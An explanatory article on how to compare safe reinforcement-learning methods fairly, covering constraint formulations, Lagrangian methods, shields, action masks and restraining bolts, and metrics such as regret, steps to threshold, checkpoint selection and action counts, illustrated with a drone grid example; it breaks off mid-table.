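# How to compare safe reinforcement-learning methods fairly: metrics and number of training runs

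## What is being compared when two safe learners are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers that rate the results, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go this way, and engineers have since applied the technique to robots, cars and factories. The errors can do harm, since an agent may have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that limit such harm during training, afterwards, or both. There are dozens of these methods, and new papers regularly report that theirs beats the older ones. To judge such a claim, one needs to know how the methods work and what it means for one to beat another, which is less obvious than it seems.

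### A drone, a grid and a no-fly zone

The following task introduces the vocabulary. It is similar to the drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), but simpler. A delivery drone flies over a grid five cells wide and three cells high, and must carry a parcel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner. The three cells between these corners are a no-fly zone. Gusts from the north blow over the three cells directly above the zone. Each time the drone enters one of these cells, it has a 5 per cent chance of drifting one cell south, into the zone.

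The state is the cell the drone occupies, and the actions are its four possible moves (north, east, south, west). After each move the drone receives a reward, here −1 per move and an extra +20 on delivery. An episode is one flight from start to delivery, and its return is the sum of its rewards, so a six-move flight has a return of 20 − 6 = 14. These terms follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. A Markov decision process is a task in which the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Many authors also discount the return, giving later rewards less weight, but this is unnecessary on a grid this small.

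A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means improving the policy. To do this, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best to find out whether they are better than they look.

The reward does not discourage the drone from entering the no-fly zone, and a drone that enters it keeps flying. A separate signal, the cost, records this unsafe event. It is 1 the first time the drone enters the zone in an episode and 0 otherwise. We consider three routes.

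| Route | Moves | Average return | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the zone | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Along the windy row | 6 (5 after a gust) | about 14.1 | about 0.14 |
| Around, by the top row | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Each of the three gusts has a 0.05 chance of hitting, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. An agent that maximises only return will fly straight through the zone.

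### An average limit and a rule without exceptions

The usual way to state the safety problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds the cost signal and a cost limit *d* to the ordinary task and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[return of π] subject to E[cost of π] ≤ *d*,

where E stands for the average over episodes. With *d* = 0.2, the windy row is acceptable and the straight route is not. But the limit also admits a policy that flies around the zone four times out of five and straight through it the fifth time, since that averages exactly 0.2. An average limit constrains the long-run total and leaves any single flight free.

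Requiring that a safety rule never be broken is a different problem from limiting average cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety constraint, and several require it to hold with probability 1, either over each whole episode or at every step. On the grid, only the top row satisfies "never enter the zone". The two formulations are equivalent at *d* = 0, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. When *d* is above zero, they can differ widely. On a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a standard method called TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but a tenth of its episodes cost 51 or more.

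### How the main families work

**Lagrangian methods** train the agent to maximize return minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit *d* and falls, but never below zero, while the average cost is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. For the drone, the straight route maximizes this objective when λ is below about 2.2, the windy row does when λ is between about 2.2 and 15, and going around does when λ is above about 15.

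Suppose *d* = 0.2 and the agent always adopts the best route for the current λ. While it flies straight through, the cost is 1 and λ rises. Once λ passes 2.2, the agent switches to the windy row, where the cost is 0.14, and λ falls until the straight route is best again. Over many episodes the average cost settles at 0.2, which meets the constraint, with roughly one flight in fifteen going straight through. But the agent follows only one route at a time, so which route becomes the final policy depends on when training stops.

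Real agents adapt more slowly than this idealised one, which adds overshoot to the oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these dynamics and damped them by updating λ with the kind of controller engineers use to hold a temperature steady. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same purpose, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a broadly recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. Lagrangian methods nevertheless dominate safe learning without a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). They are simple to add to an existing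 algorithm and don't require anyone to describe the environment first.

**Shields** leave the agent's objective unchanged but replace any unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement from projection. Replacement uses a random safe action or one from a fail-safe controller, while projection uses the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. To identify safe actions, Koenighofer and colleagues work backwards from the forbidden states. They mark every state from which the environment can force the agent into a forbidden state, whatever the agent does. They then do the same for the marked states, and repeat until there are no new states to mark. A shield that tolerates no risk blocks every move into a windy cell, because a single gust could force the drone into a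 forbidden state. This leaves the drone only the top row.

A probabilistic shield is more lenient. It permits an action if the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps is at most a threshold ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. With ε = 0.05, the shield permits every move into a windy cell, because the drone could always climb to the top row next. But the drone can instead take the 5 per cent risk three times in a row, in which case 14 per cent of flights enter the zone. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of judging each action separately. However, allowing some risk helped in their own windy grid, where agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with a threshold of zero.

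**Action masks** act earlier, removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses (some authors call this pre-shielding). At the drone's starting cell, the mask would remove "east". Masks can also depend on history. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives each action a logical formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only while its formula is true. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second, so the agent may open the valve only if the tank holds 93 litres or less, which keeps the level from rising above 99. Whoever sets that limit has to know the valve's timing and maximum flow rate.

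**Restraining bolts**, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, leave every action available and change the reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) expresses a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack". The agent earns extra reward when events satisfy the rule. A small automaton tracks progress on the rule and passes it to the agent, which would otherwise have no record of who already has a drink. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds on a variant that punishes violations, because an agent rewarded for compliance may drag out the episode to collect more reward. On the grid, this punishment is a fixed penalty for entering the zone. With a penalty of 1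 the drone flies straight through, with 5 it takes the windy row, and with 20 it flies around. A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training, whereas a restraining bolt needs it set in advance.

### Which of them guarantee safety

Shields and masks can guarantee it. Lagrangian methods and restraining bolts, in the forms that people mostly use, cannot.

A shield or mask guarantees safety only under certain conditions. Krasowski and colleagues require that the agent start in a provably safe state, that a method exist for verifying actions, and that the model used for verification cover all the relevant behaviour of the real system. Every state the agent can reach must also have a safe action; *Pure-Past Action Masking* assumes that the mask always permits at least one. Under these conditions, safety follows by induction, because each safe action leads to a state that also has a safe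 action. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues on a pendulum and a quadrotor, all the provably safe methods were in fact safe. The accuracy of the model is the condition most open to doubt. If the wind over the real grid also reached the top row and pushed the drone two cells at a time, the shield would still permit the route around, and some of those flights would end in the zone. Koenighofer and colleagues also point out that a shield that keeps a system out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that the vision system recognises the obstacle.

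A table in the survey by Wachi and colleagues marks which algorithms are provably safe during training and which only after convergence. The PPO-, TRPO- and PID-Lagrangian methods, which most papers use as baselines, have neither mark. Some related methods do have guarantees. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses the constraint violation averaged over training episodes, assuming that some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin and that every update comes close to the best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers. The second assumption is hard to verify when the policy is a neural network.

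Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues state in *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023) that a bolt provides no safety guarantee, because it only changes the reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that a policy that is optimal for their punishments commits as few violations as possible, counting later ones for less, but their proof doesn't cover violations during training. The effect can still be large in practice. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents to play Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. With one learning algorithm, violations fell from 3.7 per game to 0.0089, or about one in 110 games, and the average score fell from 1,490 to 869, since eating ghosts earns points.

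A penalty alone can also fail badly. In one comparison in *NormGym* (2026), penalties for rule-breaking and collisions cut an agent's task success from 100 to 10.7 per cent, while the share of episodes with both success and compliance rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. This is not direct evidence against restraining bolts, because the agent had to infer the rule, whereas a bolt reports the rule's progress. But it does show that penalising violations does not guarantee that the agent will learn to avoid them.

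### Algorithm, run and policy

A shield's guarantee covers every episode of every training run, whereas the theorem about bolts covers only the optimal policy, which a given run may never reach. Similar differences confuse comparisons between methods, because papers use a single name, such as "PPO-Lagrangian", for three different things.

An algorithm consists of the rule for updating the policy, the network and all the settings. A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch, and the policy is the result. Each run has its own seed, the number that starts the program's random generator, and so its own sequence of explored actions and gusts. The same algorithm can be run any number of times, and the resulting policies may differ. For example, one drone may settle on the windy row and another, trained with the same algorithm, on the top row.

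Let *X* be the average return of the policy that a run produces. For a fixed policy, *X* is a fixed number, which can be estimated as precisely as needed with more test flights. For the algorithm, *X* is a random quantity, and each run draws one value of it. "Algorithm A is better than algorithm B" is therefore a claim about two distributions, and it is incomplete until it specifies which feature of them is being compared. Suppose that each flight lasts at most 50 moves. In four fifths of A's runs, the drone finds the windy row and the return is 14.1. In the remaining fifth, it never learns to deliver and the return is −50. In all of B's runs, it takes the route around and the return is 12. A single run of A will beat a single run of B 80 per cent of the time, but A's mean is only about 1.3, compared with 12 for B. Someone who can train several drones and keep the best should choose A, while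 someone who can train only one would probably choose B.

Distributions like A's occur in practice. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated them from 250 samples each for a common algorithm, the deep Q-network, and found many that were skewed or had two peaks. In a simulated moon-landing task, one hyperparameter setting had a long tail of poor runs. An experiment with three seeds would most likely have missed that tail and shown only the good peak. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting a confidence interval if the mean is of interest, and suggests considering a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of the runs themselves, if the researcher cares how individual agents turn out.

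In their Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler distinguish between testing a policy and testing the algorithm that learned it. They average each result over 20 independently learned policies and test each policy for 10,000 games, which gives 200,000 games but only 20 observations of the algorithm. They first searched for good punishment sizes, then evaluated the best settings separately rather than report the best performance from the search, which would be biased upwards. The best policy's score reflects one lucky run, so it is useful to anyone who wants that policy but can mislead anyone who plans to train a new one.

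### Training in a simulator and training in the world

Which features of the runs matter depends on where the runs take place. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent learns in a simulator and acts in the real world only afterwards. In a simulator, the drone can enter the no-fly zone ten thousand times and use up nothing but computing time. Only the final policy matters then, so a method that explores recklessly may be the better choice if it finds a better route as a result. This assumes that the simulator resembles the place where the drone will fly.

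Some agents have to learn on the real system. *Pure-Past Action Masking* gives autonomous cars and chemical processes as examples, where unrestricted exploration can end in catastrophe before training is over. For these agents, the rewards and violations during training have real consequences, and a test of the finished policy will not reveal those violations.

A Lagrangian learner might enter the no-fly zone on 300 of its first 2,000 flights and then settle on the windy row, while a masked learner never enters the zone and settles on the top row. If they train in a simulator and the cost limit is 0.2, the Lagrangian learner is better, by 14.1 to 12. If they train on real flights and the zone is a school, the Lagrangian learner has flown over the school 300 times before its policy is ready for use.

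## Should a method be judged while it learns or by the policy it ends with?

Which of the two drones was better depended on whether training flights counted. Commonly used scores also differ in whether they count performance during training. They all summarise the learning curve, which plots return against the amount of training, but they can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

### Five scores from one curve

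Suppose an agent trains for *N* episodes and earns returns G₁, …, G_N. Let J(π) be the average return of a fixed policy π, π_t the policy after *t* training steps, and J* the average return of the best policy the rules allow.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cumulative reward | G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N |
| Training-average reward | (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N |
| Regret | N × J* − (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) |
| Steps to threshold τ | smallest *t* for which J(π_u) ≥ τ at every *u* from *t* to the end of training |
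| Final-policy return | J(π), where π is the policy when training stops |

If two methods train for the same number of episodes on the same task, the first three scores always rank them the same way, because *N* and J* are the same for both. With unequal numbers they may not. *eRLT* (2026) contains an example, in which a real robot learns to insert a USB plug. Each method had a budget of 80 attempts, some of them with assistance. A version of a method called DSRL made 57 attempts unaided and succeeded in 20, while a method called RLT made 44 and succeeded in 18. DSRL has more successes, but RLT has the higher success rate, 41 per cent to 35. Counting every assisted attempt as a failure would put DSRL ahead again. (The method that the paper introduces beat both, with 46 successes in 66 unaided attempts.)

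Regret measures how much reward an agent lost while learning, compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start. Suppose the best policy that keeps a drone out of a no-fly zone earns J* = 12 per flight. A learner that averages 9 over its first hundred flights has a regret of 300. A learner that flies through the zone and earns 16 per flight has a regret of −400 over the same number of flights, so a low regret may only mean that the agent broke the rule. Calculating regret also requires knowing J*, which is easy on a small grid and usually impossible elsewhere.

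A learning curve can plot the rewards that the agent earned in training, including those from exploratory moves. Alternatively, training can be paused at intervals to test how good the current policy is with exploration switched off, and the curve can plot those test results. An agent that explores a lot can do badly on the first curve and well on the second.

Tests happen only at certain points, called checkpoints, so researchers usually join them with straight lines and take the area underneath. If the returns are J₁, …, J_K at steps t₁, …, t_K, the training average is

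1/(t_K − t₁) × Σ ½(J_k + J_{k+1})(t_{k+1} − t_k).

*eRLT* applies this formula to each run separately and then averages over runs. It uses the raw values, even though its plots also show smoothed ones.

### Two learners whose curves cross

The numbers in this example are invented. Methods A and B train for the same amount of time, and a researcher tests their policies at five equally spaced checkpoints.

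| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Return of B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If each checkpoint stands for a fifth of training, A has the higher training average, 0.726 to 0.61 (0.73 to 0.63 by the straight-line formula). A also reaches 0.7 first, at the second checkpoint rather than the third. But B has the better final policy, 0.95 to 0.80, and only B reaches 0.9. The measures favor different methods because A learns fast and levels off while B starts slowly and gets further, not because of noise.

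Which method counts as faster depends on the threshold. If we interpolate linearly between checkpoints, the two curves cross at a return of about 0.76. A reaches any threshold below that first and B any threshold above it, so a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the curves can choose the winner. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, deals with this by plotting steps to threshold over a range of thresholds. Researchers can also take the threshold from outside the experiment, such as the success rate a factory needs before it can use the robot.

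The length of training matters just as much. If the experiment had stopped at the third checkpoint, A would have won on the final policy too, by 0.75 to 0.70. After five checkpoints, A's returns add up to 3.63 and B's to 3.05. If training continues and both methods hold their last value, A's lead of 0.58 shrinks by 0.15 at each further checkpoint, and B passes A at the ninth, by 6.85 to 6.83. So if the experiment stops anywhere from the fourth checkpoint to the eighth, B leads on the final policy and A leads on the training average. In a much longer experiment, the averages approach 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B, and B leads on both scores.

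A training average also hides the shape of the curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* likens averaging to fitting a horizontal line to the curve. A method that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1.0 has the same average as one that falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2, but the second ends with a much worse policy. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), an early critique of how researchers scored agents on Atari games, described two algorithms whose performance plummeted during training while the deep Q-network's was more stable. Neither the area under the curve nor the score of the best policy captured the collapse.

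### Reaching a threshold, and never reaching it

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines time to threshold as the first measurement above the threshold. One lucky test can satisfy that definition long before the agent has learned anything useful. The definition in the table above is stricter because the agent must stay above the threshold until training ends. With noisy tests this may be too strict, because a single unlucky result near the end moves the recorded time to after that result. As a compromise, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests requiring, for example, three measurements in a row above the threshold, and separately counting how often the agent later drops below it. For safe learners, the textbook adds a safety condition to the threshold, such as a violation rate below 0.01.

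Some runs never reach the threshold, and how a researcher treats them can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose method C reaches the threshold after 200,000 steps in six of ten runs and never reaches it in the other four. Method D reaches it after 400,000 steps in all ten runs.

Leaving out the failed runs makes C look twice as fast as D. Another common approach is to count each failed run as taking the full training length. If training lasted a million steps, C's mean is 520,000 steps and D looks faster. If it lasted 500,000 steps, C's mean is 320,000 and C looks faster, although neither method's behavior changed. A failed run gives only a lower limit on the time it would have needed, so the true mean is unknown.

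It is safer to report the share of runs that reached the threshold, here 60 per cent for C and 100 per cent for D, together with the median time, counting failures as slower than any success. C's median is then 200,000 steps whichever length the researcher chose. If most runs fail, the median is reported as "more than a million steps". A plot of the share of runs that have reached the threshold by each training step shows both measures. C's line would jump to 60 per cent at 200,000 steps and stay there, and D's would jump to 100 per cent at 400,000.

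### Testing the final policy

The last few training episodes are a poor guide to how well the final policy performs, because the policy was still changing and the agent was still exploring. A proper test freezes the policy, turns exploration off and averages the return over many episodes whose starting states and random events were not used in training.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) tested policies at regular intervals during training. They trained agents with and without shields to cross 24 slippery grids with pits. Their program built each shield from a model it had learned from the agent's own experience. After every 1,000 training episodes, they set the exploration rate to zero, ran 1,000 test episodes and averaged the returns. Each run had 30 of these tests over 30,000 training episodes, and they repeated every experiment 30 times.

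Switching exploration off made a large difference here. At the start of training, the agents took a random action 40 per cent of the time. This rate fell by 0.01 per cent of its current value each episode, so it was still about 36 per cent after 1,000 episodes and only reached 2 per cent at the end. Agents lost 100 points for falling into a pit, so random steps beside the pits would have made many policies look far worse than they were.

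The shield stayed on during these tests. That is the right choice if the agent will also be deployed with it, because an agent that trained behind a shield has little experience of the actions it blocks and may rate them wrongly. A test without the shield is sometimes useful too, because it shows whether the agent has learned to be safe on its own.

A test should switch off exploration but keep any randomness that is part of the policy itself. The drone policy, for example, flies straight through the zone one time in five, with an average return of 12.8 and an average cost of 0.2. A test that always followed the more likely route would record a return of 12 and a cost of zero, which are the results of a different policy. The way a test selects actions can even reverse the result of a comparison. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models with reinforcement learning,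 describes a trained model that was 16.7 points ahead when it always produced the most likely next token and 23.6 points behind with its thinking mode enabled.

The number of test episodes determines how precisely a test measures a single policy. For a success rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±16 percentage points with 36 episodes, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. If two policies differ by five points, 36 episodes are far too few to tell them apart reliably.

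### Why the best checkpoint scores too high

Many researchers report the checkpoint with the highest test score instead of the last one. This inflates the score, because the top checkpoint has usually had good luck in its test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a chatbot ranking, estimates that the highest measured score among *N* equally good candidates exceeds their true score by about σ√(2 ln *N*), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores. The formula is accurate only for very large *N*. For 20 candidates it gives 2.4σ, whereas the correct figure for normally distributed errors is about 1.9σ.

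Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and does not change over 20 checkpoints. With 100 test episodes at each checkpoint, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best checkpoint will show a success rate of about 59 per cent on average. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which humanoid robots do household tasks, also has about 20 checkpoints per run and 100 test episodes for each. There, the best checkpoint scored between 5.5 and 13.6 points above the average of the last five, depending on the method.

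Luck explains only part of that gap. On a dishwasher-closing task, one method peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2, a drop much too large for sampling error. The gap also varies greatly between methods, which is a problem for comparisons. Reporting the best checkpoint favours unstable methods, because their scores have more peaks to choose from and their later declines go unreported. *BiGym 2.0* reports the average of the last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance. *What Broke & Why* describes what can happen without such a rule: a peak score of 66.7 per cent, from a test with 36 samples, fell to 55.6 on a later measurement.

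Choosing a checkpoint is fine as long as the researcher scores it on different episodes from those used to choose it. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work at a computer's command line, selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a set of validation tasks and tests it on a separate benchmark. It applies the same rule to every method, so a baseline that deteriorates late in training can still be judged by an earlier, better policy.

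Choosing this way can also produce a better policy. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They estimated the true return of every policy along the way from 500 fixed starting states, and compared three rules for deciding which policy to keep:

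- keep the last policy;
- keep the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes;
- keep the policy with the best score in short validation tests of five episodes each, which added about 20 per cent to the cost of training.

The validation rule found a better policy than the last one in about two thirds of all comparisons, and in every comparison where performance had dropped severely from its peak. The rule based on training episodes was not much better than keeping the last policy. Its averages mix episodes from several earlier policies, and PPO had already used the same data to update the policy. On the lunar-landing task, where performance hardly dropped, the last policy was good enough without validation.

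When validation is used to select a checkpoint, the score depends on both the algorithm and the selection rule. If one method is scored on a selected checkpoint and another on its last policy, the difference between their scores may reflect the selection rule more than the methods.

### CRAX: early learning and final reward

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues scored safe methods both while they learned and by the policies they ended with. Their benchmark, *CRAX* (June 2026), has eight tasks for simulated robots, each at three levels of difficulty. For example, a humanoid has to walk forward without exceeding a speed limit, a six-legged spider has to walk with certain feet off the ground, and a robot arm has to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The study compares seven safe methods and plain PPO, which ignores cost. Each method gets ten runs per task, each 500 million steps long, with a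 cost limit of 25 per episode. Because the simulator runs on a graphics processor, all the experiments took two weeks. The authors estimate that they would have taken close to a year on the most widely used older benchmark.

The main results are the final policy's reward and cost. According to the paper's main text, these are averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but according to an appendix, they come from training episodes. The difference could matter because training episodes include any randomness the agent uses to explore.

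For learning speed, the paper defines reward efficiency:

RewEff = 1/(R* × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ R(t) dt, with the integral running from T₀ to T₁.

Here R(t) is the method's return after *t* training steps, so the integral divided by T₁ − T₀ is the training average. R* is the highest final return among the compared methods on the task, and a final return is the average over the last tenth of the curve. R* excludes PPO because PPO ignores the cost limit, and its returns on some tasks are so high that including them would bring every safe method's score close to zero.

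The paper reports reward efficiency for four methods at the easiest level. P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit, has the highest average over the eight tasks, 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian has 0.51 and PPO-PID, the variant with a controller for the multiplier, has 0.48. The final rewards give a different picture. If one divides each final reward by the best of the four on that task and averages over tasks, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian are level at 0.825. P3O's advantage is therefore that it learns sooner. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks but finished ahead of both on only four. (It also exceeded the cost limit the most during training, which matters a great deal if the training is real.)

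On the humanoid's speed-limit task, PPO-PID was more efficient than PPO-Lagrangian but had a slightly lower final reward, 2,416 against 2,443. That one per cent difference could easily be chance. Efficiency and final reward agree more closely for FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update can move the policy. On three tasks, it was the most efficient of the four methods and had the highest final reward, but on three others it barely learned at all.

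The weakness of reward efficiency is that R* depends on which other methods are in the study. In the invented example, R* is 0.95, so A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.64. If someone adds a third method that ends at 1.90, these scores fall to 0.38 and 0.32, though neither A nor B has changed. The order of A and B stays the same on a single task, but it can change when scores are averaged over several tasks. Suppose that A has training averages of 60 and 40 on two tasks, B has 40 and 55, and the best final return on each task is 100. A leads by 0.50 to 0.475. If a new method reaches 200 on the first task, the weight of that task halves and B leads by 0.375 to 0.35.

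Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative to the methods being compared. They also write that the best method on each task scores close to 1, but this is true only if that method learns quickly. In the example, B has the best final policy but scores 0.64.

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar score, which first subtracts a random agent's return and counts anything below that as zero. Subtracting a baseline makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare. But the top of the scale is still the best return in the study, and the cut-off at zero hides how bad the worst early policies were. Using a fixed reference value for each task instead, such as a published score or a known optimum, would let later studies compare their results with earlier ones.

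### Does a safety mechanism slow learning down?

Experiments so far show that making an agent safe can either slow its learning or speed it up. One might expect a slowdown, since a safe agent can try fewer things.

In Cocktail Party, a robot on a grid of 25 cells serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It must not give alcohol to children, and each guest may have only one drink and one snack. Varricchione and colleagues trained one robot with an action mask on "serve" and another with a restraining bolt for the same rules, using the same learning algorithm for both. Each robot trained for ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the reward over successive blocks of 100 episodes and plotted the median of the ten runs, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

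The masked agent had the higher median reward and learned sooner how to complete all four serving tasks. The paper attributes this to the smaller number of actions. The agent doesn't have to learn to avoid serving the wrong guest, because the mask already prevents it.

This result covers reward during training. Both agents kept an exploration rate of 0.2 to the end, so roughly one action in five was random. A random "serve" by the masked robot always follows the rules, but a random "serve" by the robot with the bolt may waste a drink on someone who has already had one. Part of the gap between the curves may therefore come from exploration, and the gap might shrink in a test of the final policies. Medians and quartiles also hide rare failures, since two complete failures in ten runs would barely have moved the median or the lower quartile.

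Tappler and colleagues found a similar benefit on some of their "zigzag" grids, where pits lie close to the direct path. On the three smallest, the shield made almost no difference. From the fourth size upwards, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. Once the unshielded agents had found the goal, they improved faster. On the fourth grid, they took about 1,000 episodes to go from first reaching the goal to reaching it fairly consistently, while the shielded agents took 3,000. The shielded agents still became fairly consistent sooner, after 10,000 episodes rather than 15,000. On the two largest grids, the unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently within 30,000 episodes, so they have no time to threshold.

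The likely reason is that falling into a pit ends the episode. Without a shield, an agent on a long path keeps falling into pits before it reaches the reward at the far end. On another set of grids, where the pits were farther from the best paths, the shielded and unshielded curves were nearly identical.

Bridge Crossing, a test environment in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), shows the opposite effect. The paper's shield keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit. The agent starts on one side of a lava field in a grid of 400 cells and earns 1 point for reaching the other side. Each move has a 4 per cent chance of going in a random wrong direction, and the probability of falling into the lava must stay below 1 per cent. PPO converged almost immediately without the shield and took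 significantly longer with it, but reached a return of about 1 in both cases.

The authors' explanation is that the two agents had to find different routes. If safety does not matter, the best route is straight up. The safe route leads over a bridge in one version of the task and around the lava in the other, and both take longer to discover. The shield may also have slowed learning by making the problem larger, because the agent has to choose how much risk to allow itself in the next state as well as where to move. But the shield also made the problem larger in the other environments, where the shielded agent was only slightly slower than plain PPO, so the longer route is probably the main reason.

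In Bridge Crossing, PPO quickly solved an easier problem than the shielded agent faced, and its solution breaks the rule. This result therefore doesn't show that the shield is the worse method. It is fairer to compare the shielded agent with methods that have to respect the same limit. The study included two of these, PPO-Lagrangian and an older method called CPO. The shielded agent clearly outperformed both, and neither optimised the reward in every environment.

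### Which score suits which use

In principle, the choice of score follows from what happens to the agent during and after training. Let *w* be the weight of rewards earned in training. It is 0 in a simulator and 1 if the agent learns on the job. Let *M* be the amount of work that the final policy will do afterwards, measured in the same units as training. The total value of a method is then

*w* × (cumulative reward in training) + *M* × (final-policy return).

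For the invented learners, this is 3.63*w* + 0.80*M* for A and 3.05*w* + 0.95*M* for B, so B is better whenever *M* is more than about 3.9 times *w*. If training happens in a simulator, B is better however little the policy is used afterwards. If the agent learns on the job, B is better only if the agent then keeps working for at least the length of four more checkpoints.

Final-policy return is the right score for an agent trained in a simulator, and cumulative reward is right for one that learns in the real world. If the people who deploy a frozen policy will pick a checkpoint by validation, the experiment should do the same. Regret can replace cumulative reward when J* is known, and it also shows how much room for improvement was left. Training-average reward is useful for comparing how efficiently methods learn within a fixed budget, but it is a poor measure of the final policy.

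Steps to threshold is the best score when a method must meet a definite standard and training is expensive. If a warehouse needs a robot that succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempts, and every day of training costs money, A is the better choice because it reaches 70 per cent in fewer steps. B's higher eventual success rate matters only if the warehouse comes to need it.

Researchers who propose a general method usually don't know how others will use it, so they can't settle on a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting both the learning curve and the final performance, so that readers can weigh the two for their own use.

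## What does the number of actions show?

Papers on safe learning often report a number of actions as well as the reward. This number can be any of four quantities, each used to answer a different question.

| Quantity | What it counts | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action count | Actions the agent takes in one episode | How quickly does the policy finish its task? |
| Training steps | Actions the agent takes in the whole of training | How much experience did learning need? |
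| Changed actions | Steps in which the safety mechanism overrides the agent | How much does the agent rely on the mechanism? |
| Available actions | Actions the mechanism leaves for the agent to choose from | How restrictive is the mechanism? |

The same drone can have all four numbers, and none of them can be calculated from the others. For example, it might need 8 moves per delivery after training for 40,000 moves, with a shield that overrides one move in fifty and allows three of the four possible moves on average.

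### When the action count only repeats the return

In the drone task, if every flight ends in a delivery, the return is 20 minus the number of moves, so a return of 14 and an action count of 6 are the same result. Discounting also makes the return depend on the number of moves. If a reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each move, a delivery reward of 1 is worth 0.94 after six moves and 0.92 after eight.

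In fixed-length tasks, the action count is the same for every policy. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses simulated navigation tasks that always last 1,000 steps. A robot that reaches its goal gets a new one, so a faster robot earns a higher return in the same number of actions.

The number of actions adds information when the reward ignores time. In the Bridge Crossing task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shielded and unshielded agents ended with about the same return, because a crossing earned 1 point no matter how many of the 600 allowed actions it took. The average number of actions would have shown how much longer the safe route was.

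A high count can also be good. In *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020), agents steer snakes that have to survive as long as possible, so the number of actions is practically the score. After 10 million training steps, episodes lasted a little over 250 steps without an action mask, about 300 with a mask that blocked moves into walls, and more than 350 with a mask that blocked forbidden moves.

### A drone that looks fast because it crashes

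Suppose that drone P delivers its parcel in every episode and always takes 14 actions. Drone Q crashes after 3 actions in half its episodes and delivers in 8 actions in the other half. There are several reasonable ways to average their action counts, and Q looks better on all of these:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
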